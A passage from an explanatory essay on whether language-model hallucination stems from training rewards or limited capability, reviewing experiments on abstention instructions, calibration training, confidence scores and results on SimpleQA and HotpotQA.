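Her results give this argument limited support. On 50 questions, an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking cut false answers from 38% to 0 for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 0 for GPT-4o, while the external check alone left 20% and 18%. The check failed mostly when two sources contradicted each other, because the models picked one source and stuck to it. The instruction did worse with the older GPT-3.5, which abstained on only 62 of 100 questions that came with no evidence. But the prompt plainly contained no evidence, so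 GPT-3.5 may have failed to follow the instruction rather than misjudged what it knew. In *I-CALM*, Llama answered almost no questions under the simple instruction, which is better evidence that an instruction can change how often a model answers without making it good at choosing which questions to answer.

### New subjects and longer answers

Training on one subject also improves a model's caution on others, but much less. After training on mathematics alone, the 4-billion-parameter model of Wu and colleagues was close to perfectly calibrated on the AIME mathematics competition, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and reduced the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. The model was still far too confident on these questions, of which it answered only about 6% correctly.

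The model that He and colleagues trained to follow targets did little better on such facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the accuracy of the answers it gave was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model with right-or-wrong training. Its score with penalties for errors did improve, so it must have abstained more often. Its training questions came from mathematics and from HotpotQA, which supplies documents with its questions, so it had little practice at judging its own memory.

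Long answers are harder still, because one reply can mix true and false claims. Gao and colleagues say that their three rewards suit such answers less well, and the tests of I-CALM covered only short ones. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution. They could grade only the final answers, so they used the lowest confidence among the steps as the confidence of the whole solution. On difficult problems, the AUROC for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the method needs a final answer to grade, which a biography doesn't have.

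### What success shows

These experiments are the best support for the incentive view. Changing the reward greatly changed how often the same model stated falsehoods. The improvement did not depend on added knowledge, since in most comparisons the more cautious model gave fewer right answers than the other. Right-or-wrong rewards also removed abstentions that the models had previously made, so changing the reward can reduce abstention as well as increase it.

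But a reward cannot make a model selective if nothing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and every answer looks equally likely to be right. Under the three-way reward, each answer earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model does best by always abstaining. If it is right 60% of the time, it does best by always answering. The Llama model in *TruthRL* answered some questions and abstained on others, and it kept far more of its right answers than random abstention would have. It must have had, or acquired, some information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

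It is less clear whether the model already had this signal before the training. The models in I-CALM and those that Kumaran and colleagues studied abstained selectively without such training, so the ability can exist beforehand. The results of Damani and colleagues suggest the same for HotpotQA. The stated confidence of their model trained with a right-or-wrong reward was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier score reached 0.69, so on these questions the training may mainly have taught the model to report a signal it already had. On the six other sets of questions, the second model's stated confidence did better than the first model's probabilities, with an average AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60, so the training may also have improved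 the signal. A defender of the capability view could fairly call that a gain in intelligence, in the sense of awareness of one's limits, though a narrow one, since accuracy changed little.

The models these groups retrained had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, and the companies behind the leading chatbots have not published comparable experiments. Changing rewards can reduce hallucination in small models, but no one has yet measured how much of the hallucination in the largest models comes from their rewards.
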